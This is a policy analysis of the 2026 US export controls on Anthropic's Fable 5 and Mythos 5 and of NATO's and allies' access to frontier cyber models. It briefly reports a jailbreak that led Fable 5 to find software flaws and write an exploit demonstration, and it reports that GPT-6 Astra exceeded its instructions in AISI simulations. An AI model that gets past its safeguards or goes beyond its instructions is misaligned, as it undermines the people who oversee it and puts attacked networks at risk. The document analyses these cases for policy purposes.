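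Applying such controls to a chatbot was new. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had generally treated selling computing power over the internet as a service, not an export, and someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The firm warned that indirect use might also count as an export. For example, a company might make an export without noticing if its coding tool automatically passed a foreign employee's request to Fable 5.

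American export rules can distinguish between allies and rivals. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, with easier terms for companies based in 18 allied and partner countries. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It might otherwise have kept serving its American customers. Its other models stayed available. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers of Mythos Preview, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept that version, while ENISA had no access. When the Five Eyes cyber agencies published their joint advice to use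 AI in defence, on 22 June, the order still barred citizens of four of the five countries from Anthropic's newest models.

### Was the order justified?

The government acted because of a reported jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that bypassed all of Fable 5's safeguards would let anyone with a subscription use the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5. The administration was worried about military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

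Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found the technique. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit task produced the same demonstration. One was the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, so in this instance a Chinese company already had any capability that the order kept from China.

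Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others can repeat the comparison. The company also reports that CAISI, the US government's testing body, found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government's position is easier to defend on timing, because three days after the launch it could not be sure that the technique did not allow anything worse. It could reasonably have asked for a short halt while CAISI checked. Nationality was still a poor test of who was dangerous, because a foreign spy could use a stolen American account.

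*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports differing views on who was to blame for the order. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, called it "cartoonish" and could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were.

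### The conditions for lifting it

The Commerce Department eased its controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026), which were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, the department lifted them on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

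In a letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do. The company would look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity to the US government, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Sobhan reported that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

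Anthropic separately promised "designated government partners" early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them. It also promised to show these partners its reports on misuse before publication. It made these promises under the heading of partnership with the US government and offered nothing comparable to allies. If one of these reports described an attack on a German hospital, the German government would learn of it early only if the US government or Anthropic chose to share it.

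OpenAI came under similar pressure, though without a formal order. At the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed a full launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

### The quarrel around the Ankara summit

NATO's leaders were due to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore access for Glasswing's foreign members. The Next Web, drawing on Politico's reporting, described allies as frustrated by Washington's changes of course.

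The summit's agenda included emerging technologies, but an official told Politico that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of cyber policy at NATO, explained that allies avoid formal discussion of subjects on which they disagree, and she expected them to talk informally at the summit instead. The US State Department's cyber bureau, which was being reorganised, was not sending anyone. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said she would attend partly to assure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to the models.

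Europeans drew different lessons from June. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could use every capability that adversaries could, provided they moved first. Her argument favours getting American models quickly. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to build its own AI. The State Department wanted all allies to adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", but did not say who would decide what counted as trusted.

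### Who has access now

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos and three months after the company offered it access. It may use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By contrast, ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the agency already had GPT-5.6-Cyber. The export order explains part of Anthropic's delay, but talks over terms began before the order and continued for more than two months after it ended.

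The EU's access may also be more limited than it sounds. The Next Web noted that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing, and a model with more safeguards would do worse on hacking tasks.

By then Anthropic had a newer model than Mythos 5. It had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to vetted partners in fields such as cyber security and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). ENISA did not receive it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that AISI did not get to test the model before release, although comparable American organisations did. AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April and helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch in June.

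| | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American organisations | selected partners from April | selected partners from 9 June, cut off on 12 June, over 100 cleared on 26 June | approved partners from 1 September |
| UK AI Security Institute | tested in April | tested the safeguards of the public version before launch | no test before release |
| ENISA | offered at the end of May | testing by 10 September | no access in September |

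Anthropic did not explain publicly why it had left AISI out. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more such exclusions because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart.

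The British government replied that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra just the previous week, before its release. On 1 December, AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, so OpenAI has evidently kept up the arrangement. One withheld model is weak evidence of a general policy, but it does show that AISI needed a new invitation for access to each model, even though it had tested Anthropic's earlier ones.

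American agencies gained another route on 30 November, when Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to verified defenders in the US public sector through AWS GovCloud (Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026)). GovCloud is a separate part of Amazon's cloud that American citizens run on American soil. An allied ministry has to apply through Anthropic's verification programme instead, and the US government takes part in reviewing applications for the fullest access.

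Information about access elsewhere is incomplete. Techzine lists NATO among roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing. Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so the announcement does not show which bodies in Japan, South Korea or Australia gained access. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic also made Mythos 5's abilities available through security companies' products. A Japanese bank might therefore benefit from the model without its own account.

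Japan also has companies that want to replace the American models. While the June order was in force, Tokyo's Sakana AI launched a model that it presented as an alternative to Mythos and Fable, according to *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026). 360 Security of Beijing did the same, but few allied defence ministries would want to send their code to a Chinese company.

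### How far allies depend on American permission

The events of June turned a general European complaint about dependence into a fairly precise argument:

1. An ally cannot judge how exposed it is without testing the strongest models.
2. Those models belong to a few American companies, which have to obey American law.
3. Access to them can end overnight.
4. Allied assessments of the danger therefore rest on American permission.

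Shared test results are enough for many decisions. A minister who reads that a model can attack small, weakly defended companies by itself does not need to repeat the test before telling hospitals to patch faster. But the minister cannot learn from someone else's test which of the country's own systems would be breached first.

Open-weight models help with that, because an ally can run them in private against a copy of any network it likes. Their weakness is that they trail the frontier. AISI measures hacking skill partly by the length of task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, The Decoder reported. If that rate held, the best closed model could handle tasks longer than those of a model *L* months behind by a factor of

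2^(*L* / 4.7).

AISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags the frontier by five months on single-skill hacking tasks, which gives a factor of about 2.1. CAISI estimates that its general ability lags by eight months, which gives a factor of about 3.3. An ally that tested its network only with that model could easily miss an attack that a frontier model would complete. The gap may be wider, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" the February trend. On the other hand, Kimi K3 completed one run of The Last Ones only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. A test with an open model therefore gives an ally a useful minimum estimate of its exposure, but little indication of how much worse the true figure is.

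Europe might be able to test its networks with strong models of its own. The French company Mistral builds general-purpose models and has formed a defence alliance with Helsing, a German maker of military AI. The European Commission published a wider plan on 7 July, the day the Ankara summit opened. In *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission promises a European capacity for evaluating models, which should be working in 2027, and guidance on how European organisations can get access to advanced models. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also building a secure platform for testing AI in simulated networks, due by the end of 2026. A competition and public investment are meant to encourage the development of European models.

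Most of the plan would make Europe better at testing models, which is easier than obtaining them. A laboratory with excellent simulated networks still needs a frontier model to test in them. The plan's funding for European models may eventually supply one, but the Commission gives no date. In the meantime, it tells organisations to start with the AI that is already available, including open-source models.

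Since 2 August the European Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models, which let it demand access to evaluate a model and fine a company that refuses. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 less than six weeks later, though the Commission has not said whether the new powers made any difference. They would be of little use against another export order, because a company could not give the Commission access while obeying a US Commerce Department order to withhold it. The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a defence ministry cannot rely on it.

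The June order showed that allies can lose access overnight. How much harm this does depends on how they use the model. An evaluator who loses a model for 18 days still has earlier test results and can resume later, but a hospital security team that uses it to investigate network break-ins may need it during that time. Allies therefore become more dependent as they move from testing to daily use, as the Five Eyes agencies and the State Department are urging them to do.

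The US government has a serious reason to limit how many organisations have access, because any of them can be robbed or infiltrated. If each of 200 organisations had a 1 per cent chance a year of losing control of its account, and the losses were independent, the chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. With 50 organisations it would be about 39 per cent. The calculation is the same whether the organisations are in Ohio or the Netherlands, so it supports a limit on numbers and careful vetting more than a rule based on nationality. American officials can inspect and prosecute an American company more easily than a Dutch one, though an agreement with the Dutch government could partly remedy this.

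The United States would also gain from letting allies test the models. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026), a RAND study, compares four futures that differ in how open advanced models become and where AI creates economic value. Cooperation on evaluation, testing and compatible standards benefits the United States in all four. Giambertoni also regards European wariness of dependence as a legitimate response to an unequal relationship.

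Allies can form a sound general view of the danger without American permission, but they need it to find out how their own systems would hold up against the strongest models. That permission may not be enough, because the companies that make the models also set limits.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest example of such limits comes from the United States. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic asked for two exceptions, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The designation required the armed forces to stop using Anthropic's models and barred defence contractors from using them in government contracts, as Kahn describes.

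Anthropic challenged this in court, with mixed results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November. According to RUSI, President Trump had said after a G7 meeting that the company was no longer a national security threat, but the case continued.

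The government has meanwhile kept using Anthropic's products. The Next Web reported in July that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was among the agencies testing Mythos for cyber defence and espionage.

This quarrel can affect allies that have no part in it. A British arms manufacturer with a Pentagon contract could not use Claude for that work, even if the British government wanted the firm to protect its factories with Claude. Anthropic might also refuse uses that an allied army asks for. It refused its own government at considerable cost, so it may well refuse a smaller customer.

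The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Norway's defence ministry could raise the same concern about any model that runs on an American company's computers. The Pentagon could turn to other American suppliers, but doing so would not resolve the concern for Norway.

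## Common cyber defence in NATO and other alliances

Norway's defence ministry would face the same dependence inside NATO, because the alliance now uses American frontier models to protect its own networks. How much this protection helps Norway depends on which networks NATO covers and which it leaves to its members.

NATO protects the networks it owns, such as those that link its headquarters. Each of the 32 members protects the other systems on its territory, including those of its army and hospitals. A member that can't cope with an attack alone may ask for help, and the others decide what to send.

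NATO members agreed in 2014 that a cyber attack could trigger Article 5 of the alliance's founding treaty, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, has repeated that a large attack could qualify in some circumstances, according to InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026). The members have never published a threshold. If Article 5 is invoked, each ally still takes only "such action as it deems necessary", so each decides for itself how to help.

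Iranian hackers disabled the Albanian government's online services in 2022. The prime minister, Edi Rama, later said he had considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. NATO's members issued a statement of support, but much of the practical help came from the United States, which sent FBI investigators and later a Cyber Command team to hunt for intruders, and from Microsoft, whose specialists examined the damage.

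### Who does what in NATO

Five alliance-level bodies share the work. Only some belong to NATO's military command, the chain of headquarters that would direct its forces in a war.

| Body | Civilian or military | Place in the military command | Main task in cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Council | civilian and political | above it | takes decisions for the whole alliance |
| Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) | civilian-led, with some military staff | outside it | runs and protects NATO's networks |
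| Cyberspace Operations Centre | military | inside it | informs commanders and plans operations |
| Integrated Cyber Defence Centre | military, civilian and industry staff | at its headquarters | brings the protection of networks and the military picture together |
| Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) | military by legal status, with civilian researchers | outside it | research, training and exercises |

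The North Atlantic Council consists of the members' ambassadors, or their ministers or leaders at larger meetings, and decides by consensus. On 13 July 2026, days after the Ankara summit, it condemned Russia's "persistent malicious cyber activities" against allies and partners and called them a threat to allied security (NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026)). The agreement of all 32 governments gives such a statement political weight, but it doesn't restore disrupted networks.

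The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) handles cyber defence for NATO's own systems. It buys much of the alliance's technology, and its NATO Cyber Security Centre watches for intruders. The centre also has a Rapid Reaction Team, and one of the team's members wrote an article about a 2025 naval exercise for NITECH, a magazine on NATO technology. Such teams can help a member country if it asks and NATO approves.

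The Cyberspace Operations Centre, which opened in 2018, is at NATO's top military headquarters in Mons, Belgium. It tells commanders what is happening in cyberspace and coordinates any effects that members volunteer from their own offensive cyber operations. In 2024, the members agreed to create the Integrated Cyber Defence Centre at the same headquarters to bring together the work of the operations centre, NCIA's security staff and NATO's intelligence analysts. They also want the new centre to warn commanders about weaknesses in privately owned infrastructure that the armed forces depend on. NATO has no power to fix these weaknesses.

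The CCDCOE in Tallinn opened in 2008, a year after a wave of cyber attacks on Estonia. NATO accredits it, but the countries that belong to the centre fund and staff it, including Japan and Ukraine, which are not in NATO. No NATO commander can give it orders, although people often mistake it for a NATO command. New Geopolitics' *Cyber Deterrence in the Age of AI* calls it NATO's hub for training, doctrine, research and "operational coordination", but the last of these is misleading because the centre runs no operations.

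### What NATO does with OpenAI's models

NATO brought frontier models into its daily work through NCIA, a civilian-led agency. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it works with NCIA to give NATO's core institutions access to its cyber security models, and that NATO had used up to 300 billion "raw input and output tokens" a month. The access comes through Daybreak. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Kunertova (2026) had urged NATO in March to agree a code of conduct for dealing with AI companies. One of her concerns was that a few suppliers might form an exclusive group.

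The 300 billion figure sounds enormous, and by one comparison it is. AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated 32-step attack, so NATO's busiest month would have paid for 3,000 such attempts. But a token count measures reading and writing, and an AI agent reads the same text many times. At every step it typically sends the model the whole record of its work so far, and all of it counts again as input. If each step adds *k* tokens to the record, then *n* steps consume

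*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1) / 2

input tokens. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens at each of 1,000 steps produces a record of one million tokens and consumes about 500 million. At that rate, 300 billion tokens would cover only 600 such jobs. "Raw" presumably means that OpenAI counted the repeated text in full.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say which months the figure covers. The figure also doesn't show how many flaws NATO found. The agency seems to be at an early stage. Its general manager, Dylan Browne, expected the agency to learn about "token consumption, usage patterns and the underlying economics of AI models" from wider use, which would also help it compare rival products (Zorz, *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, 2026). So NATO may move away from OpenAI, which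 would be prudent after the June export order.

### What the 95 per cent refers to

Reports of NATO's token use often also stated that 95 per cent of the AI's findings were genuine. This figure comes from a November report by ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that handles cyber incidents for the EU's own institutions, and does not concern NATO's networks. The two bodies used several frontier models, including OpenAI's, to look for flaws in 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers then assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them, or about 84.

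That is a good result. Maintainers have complained all year about the volume of AI-written reports, and here they rejected only about four. But the percentage covers only the findings that maintainers assessed. If the models had flagged 300 potential flaws in all, for example, the 84 confirmed and four rejected would leave 212 unassessed, and the true share of genuine flaws could be anywhere between 28 and 99 per cent. The percentage also doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed, so a tool that reported only one flaw across 27 projects would score 100 per cent if that flaw was genuine.

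OpenAI gave no separate rate for its own models. The review also tested source code rather than running applications, according to a report by The Defiant cited in Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026). A real mistake in the code can be harmless if, for instance, nobody outside the organisation can reach the faulty part.

OpenAI gave more concrete examples from individual agencies. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. CERT Polska, Poland's incident response team, used the models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system for network equipment made by the Latvian company MikroTik. The Polish researchers directed the work, tested the findings on real equipment and reported them to MikroTik. When MikroTik released fixes, CERT Polska checked that they blocked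 the attacks it had seen.

| Figure | Who produced it | What OpenAI's account leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| up to 300 billion tokens a month | OpenAI, about NATO | the months, the tasks, the cost and the results |
| 95% of 88 assessed findings genuine | ENISA and CERT-EU, quoted by OpenAI | results for each model, severity, time taken to fix |
| four flaws in software used by EU institutions | OpenAI, about ENISA | severity, time taken to fix |
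| six flaws in RouterOS | OpenAI, about CERT Polska | severity, time taken to fix, how much the researchers contributed |

Severity matters because one flaw that lets an attacker take over a router is worse than ten that crash a settings page. How quickly a flaw is fixed matters even more, now that models find flaws faster than maintainers can patch them. An ally that wants to know whether its networks are safer needs to count patched machines rather than discovered flaws, which suppliers prefer to count because their products speed up discovery.

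Several national agencies, including France's ANSSI and its counterparts in Germany and Poland, now use the same models. Ukraine is not a NATO member, but its Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. OpenAI opened the programme to the country in September (Stan, 2026, in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'*). NATO, France and Ukraine therefore all deal with OpenAI, which probably has a better view of their combined work than any of them. They could compare findings, though each may prefer not to reveal weaknesses in its own software to the others.

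### AI agents at Crossed Swords

Exercises let allies try out such tools together without exposing a real network. Crossed Swords, the CCDCOE's annual exercise for people who carry out offensive cyber operations, combines those operations with physical military ones. The 2026 edition ran in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November. *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) puts attendance at more than 250 people from over 40 countries. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) calls the participants NATO operators, which is slightly imprecise because NATO has 32 members, so at least nine of the countries came from outside it.

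NATO's Crossed Swords exercise included a new training component in which participants used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents for cyber operations (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). The operators worked alongside their agents, and the instructors emphasised human oversight.

OpenAI sells its models for defence but also supports an exercise in attack. The exercise passes the test of consent, because the organisers own the target networks and have invited the attack. However, participants can take what they learn home to a military cyber command, and OpenAI has no say over how they use it there.

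Human oversight is the part that most needs testing, because it gets harder as agents get faster. If one operator supervises ten agents that each act every ten seconds, the agents take 3,600 actions an hour, too many for anyone to approve. If they had to stop for permission only before risky steps, say one in 200, the operator would face a manageable 18 decisions an hour. But the agents, or the rules that govern them, would then have to recognise risky steps reliably. In AISI's simulations that autumn, GPT-6 Astra went beyond its instructions more often than two older models did.

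Public accounts of Crossed Swords describe its design but give no results. Other allies would benefit from knowing how often the agents succeeded, how often they went outside the permitted targets, and whether the humans noticed in time. The organisers could publish this without revealing any country's methods, since the networks were artificial. Until they do, the exercise suggests little more than that allied operators have started learning to use agents.

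### Exercises in defence

In Locked Shields, the CCDCOE's largest exercise, national teams defend systems against a red team. In 2026 some of those systems ran in Amazon's cloud, where the company's automated tools scanned for flaws, detected intruders and collected alerts. The red team set up more than 100 deployments of an Amazon service that normally speeds up websites, and used them to disguise the commands it sent to machines it had taken over (AWS). Automated detection of this sort is very different from a frontier model that reads code and writes exploits, so the exercise is better evidence about cloud security than about frontier models.

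NATO's own main cyber defence exercise, Cyber Coalition, also took place in Estonia late in the year. InternetUA reported about 1,300 participants from 29 allies and partner countries, but it also relayed a Financial Times report that put the number above 1,800. Participants defended digital systems in their own countries this time, rather than imaginary states as in earlier years. The unnamed enemy used Russian methods and attacked energy, aviation and railways in eastern Europe and the Balkans. Ukrainian specialists took part so that others could learn from their experience.

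The change from an imaginary country to real ones may matter more than the extra people. Participants defending an imaginary country can share everything, because doing so exposes no one's real weaknesses. A Romanian officer defending Romania's own railway has to decide how much to tell the Hungarians, the same decision that delays cooperation in a real crisis.

Neither of InternetUA's reports mentions AI-run attacks in the scenario. GZERO Media's *NATO's virtual battlefield misses AI* criticised an earlier NATO exercise for leaving them out, and that criticism would be stronger now. Ellermann-Kingombe believes that AI could cut the time attackers take to exploit a newly discovered flaw from years to hours or even minutes. An exercise in which attackers move at human speed could leave participants overconfident.

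### The tenfold rise in spending

A NATO official said the alliance's spending on cyber defence had risen tenfold, according to *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2 December 2026). DiMolfetta and Konkel also report that NATO uses AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems, at a time when Canada and the United States are dealing with AI-assisted intrusions. InternetUA, relaying the Turkish outlet Harici, reports that annual spending rose from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions. Ellermann-Kingombe gave the growing threat from Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as one of the reasons for the increase.

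"Tens to hundreds" would fit a rise from $30 million to $300 million, or from $90 million to $900 million. The rate of growth is also unclear, because InternetUA gives no years. A tenfold rise over three years would mean that spending more than doubled each year (10^(1/3) ≈ 2.15). Over ten years, it would mean growth of about 26 per cent a year (10^(1/10) ≈ 1.26), most of it before frontier models could hack. AI may well explain the latest increases, but not the whole rise if it began a decade ago.

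The sums almost certainly cover only what NATO spends as an organisation, since the Pentagon alone spends more than $10 billion a year on cyber activities. US Cyber Command requested $138 million for AI in a single year, which is comparable with what NATO may have spent on all its cyber defence not long ago. This is consistent with members doing most of the defensive work themselves and therefore paying for most of it.

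In 2025 the members also promised to raise their own spending to 5 per cent of GDP within a decade, with 3.5 per cent for core defence and 1.5 per cent for indirect spending, which includes cyber security (The Record). The 1.5 per cent also covers energy, supply chains and transport, so a country with a GDP of €1 trillion could spend almost all of its €15 billion on roads and bridges and still keep its promise.

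NATO is likely to spend more on AI models. Browne said in November that NATO's leaders had agreed to adopt advanced AI models and build a transatlantic "warfighting cloud", according to EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026). The quarrel over access around the Ankara summit evidently did not deter them. NCIA is advertising €2.7 billion of business to companies over two years, though that covers far more than AI or cyber security.

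### The European Union and AUKUS

Twenty-three of NATO's members also belong to the European Union, which has built its own arrangements around civilian agencies. National incident response teams exchange technical details through one network. A second network, EU-CyCLONe, connects the officials who would manage a large cyber crisis, so they can agree on what is happening and advise their ministers. ENISA, which is testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, staffs both networks and so already has a route to every EU government.

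A group of EU member states led by Lithuania keeps Cyber Rapid Response Teams, made up of experts from several countries, to provide help on site. They activated one for Ukraine two days before Russia's invasion in February 2022. The EU also has a Cybersecurity Reserve of private companies, which it pays in advance to be ready when a member has a serious incident. Such a reserve could be a practical way to bring frontier models to a small country, because a company that already has access can bring its own account and trained staff.

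The EU has legal powers over civilian companies that NATO lacks, and can require them to report information that NATO can only request. Its NIS2 directive obliges important companies, such as electricity suppliers and railways, to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers of digital products must report within 24 hours any flaw they learn attackers are exploiting. The EU set this duty to begin in September 2026.

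AUKUS, the partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, is best known for nuclear-powered submarines, but the second part of its programme covers AI, cyber security and other technologies. The partners develop equipment together but have no joint network to defend. In a 2023 trial in England, they flew drones that used AI to look for military targets. They retrained the AI models during flight and exchanged models between countries. They have published much less about AI in cyber operations. All three belong to the Five Eyes, so they can discuss secret work on that subject there.

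AUKUS could still make it easier to share the tools. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain from export licences. But that exemption, which took years to negotiate, concerns weapons rules. It did not protect Australians and Britons from the June order against Anthropic's models, because that order came from the Commerce Department, which administers separate rules.

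### From a military finding to a civilian operator

NATO needs these civilian arrangements because it relies on networks that others own to move its forces. At its annual cyber conference on 18 November, NATO acknowledged that it increasingly depends on systems outside military control, many of them commercial, to communicate, move troops and keep operations going (The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026)). The German Marshall Fund's *NATO Needs To Target Its Spending* stresses that private companies own most of this infrastructure and struggle against the hacking units of hostile states.

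Suppose NCIA staff use a model to examine a freight-tracking program and find a flaw that would let an intruder delete shipment records. NATO uses the program to plan tank movements, and a private Polish railway uses it every day. How would the railway learn of the flaw?

The quickest way to get a fix to the railway is through the company that makes the program. NCIA reports the flaw to the company, which writes a patch and sends it to all its customers, including the railway. Nobody at the railway needs a clearance or has to know that NATO was involved. CERT Polska's work on RouterOS followed this route, and the resulting patches protect MikroTik's customers everywhere. The route fails if the company no longer supports the program, or if a member persuades NATO to keep the flaw secret because its own cyber command is using it. As far as is publicly known, NATO has no procedure like the American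 or British equities process for settling such a dispute.

If there is no patch, the warning has to pass through governments. NCIA tells the Polish defence ministry or its cyber command, which tells a civilian team such as CERT Polska, which tells the railway. The warning can stall at each step. NATO may have classified the finding because it reveals a weakness in the alliance's own planning. The defence ministry may not realise that the railway uses the same program. The railway may have nobody with a clearance, so it may receive only advice to "review access" to a system that it cannot switch off without stopping the trains.

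NATO's incident response centre and CERT-EU signed an agreement in 2016 to exchange technical information directly. This helps the EU's own institutions first, and helps a private company, such as a railway operator, only if someone passes the information on. The dispute between Türkiye, a NATO member, and Cyprus, an EU member, has long hampered wider exchange of classified information between the two organisations.

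Information also has to travel the other way, because the railway may notice the intruder first. By law, the railway must report a serious incident to the Polish authorities, who decide whether to tell NATO. Ellermann-Kingombe wants allies to practise "information-sharing" and "surge support" realistically, and Cyber Coalition's use of real countries is a step towards that.

How much speed matters depends on the attack. TVP World's *Cyber is at the center of modern war, NATO chief warns* reported the NATO chief's worry that AI leaves defenders less time to find and patch flaws. If an attacker can exploit a new flaw within hours, a warning that has to pass through three offices will probably arrive too late. Sabotage has so far taken longer. According to Ellermann-Kingombe, the December 2025 attack on Polish energy and heating plants, which Western agencies linked to Russia's FSB security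 service, took about nine months to prepare. A warning about those preparations could have taken a month to pass through government offices and still reached the plants in time.

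## Who controls offensive operations, and whose consent they need

An ally that learns of a planned attack months in advance could also try to stop it by disrupting the attackers' servers. NATO can't do this itself because it owns no offensive cyber weapons; its members own them and decide when to use them. Major General Wolfgang Renner, then head of NATO's Cyberspace Operations Centre, told a conference, "We will not perform offensive cyberspace operations" (Breaking Defense, 2018).

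Part of the reason is political. NATO presents itself as a defensive alliance, but by 2018 many of its members were building the means to attack. The Cipher Brief credits that year's summit with reconciling these positions, because the members agreed there on how to bring their own cyber attacks into NATO operations. The other reason is secrecy, because an attack that relies on an unpatched flaw stops working once the target learns of the flaw. A shared arsenal open to officials from 32 countries might therefore not stay useful for long.

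### How SCEPVA works

The arrangement the members agreed on is Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies, or SCEPVA. An "effect" is what happens to the target, such as a radar screen going blank. Suppose a NATO commander wants to send aircraft past an enemy radar at dawn:

1. The commander asks for the effect, a radar that shows nothing for 30 minutes, and leaves open how to achieve it.
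2. The Cyberspace Operations Centre coordinates the request with the members.
3. A member that thinks it can do the job decides whether to offer. No member has to.
4. NATO gives the member permission to go ahead.
5. The member plans and carries out the attack with its own staff, tools and lawyers.
6. It tells NATO as much about the result as it chooses.

*Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026), by C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre that studies military command, calls this "command without control". It defends the approach as a realistic response to members' insistence on sovereignty.

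NATO allies share less about cyber weapons than about nuclear weapons, according to *Five good reasons for NATO's pragmatic approach to offensive cyberspace operations* (2022). The United States, Britain and France each decide alone whether to use their nuclear weapons, but the allies know roughly what those weapons do and how they reach their targets, and most discuss them in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. NATO's planners start with no such knowledge of cyber weapons, although by 2022 at least 16 members had them or wanted them, and at least nine had promised to make them available.

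*Sharing Cyber Capabilities within the Alliance*, from NATO's air power centre in Germany (JAPCC), names two obstacles to SCEPVA, which are time and the voluntary nature of allies' contributions. A commander cannot build a plan around an offer that may never come. Offers will also come from few allies. The Atlantic Council finds that several large allies and a few small ones have strong cyber forces, while other small allies do not.

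### Judging a weapon that an ally never sees

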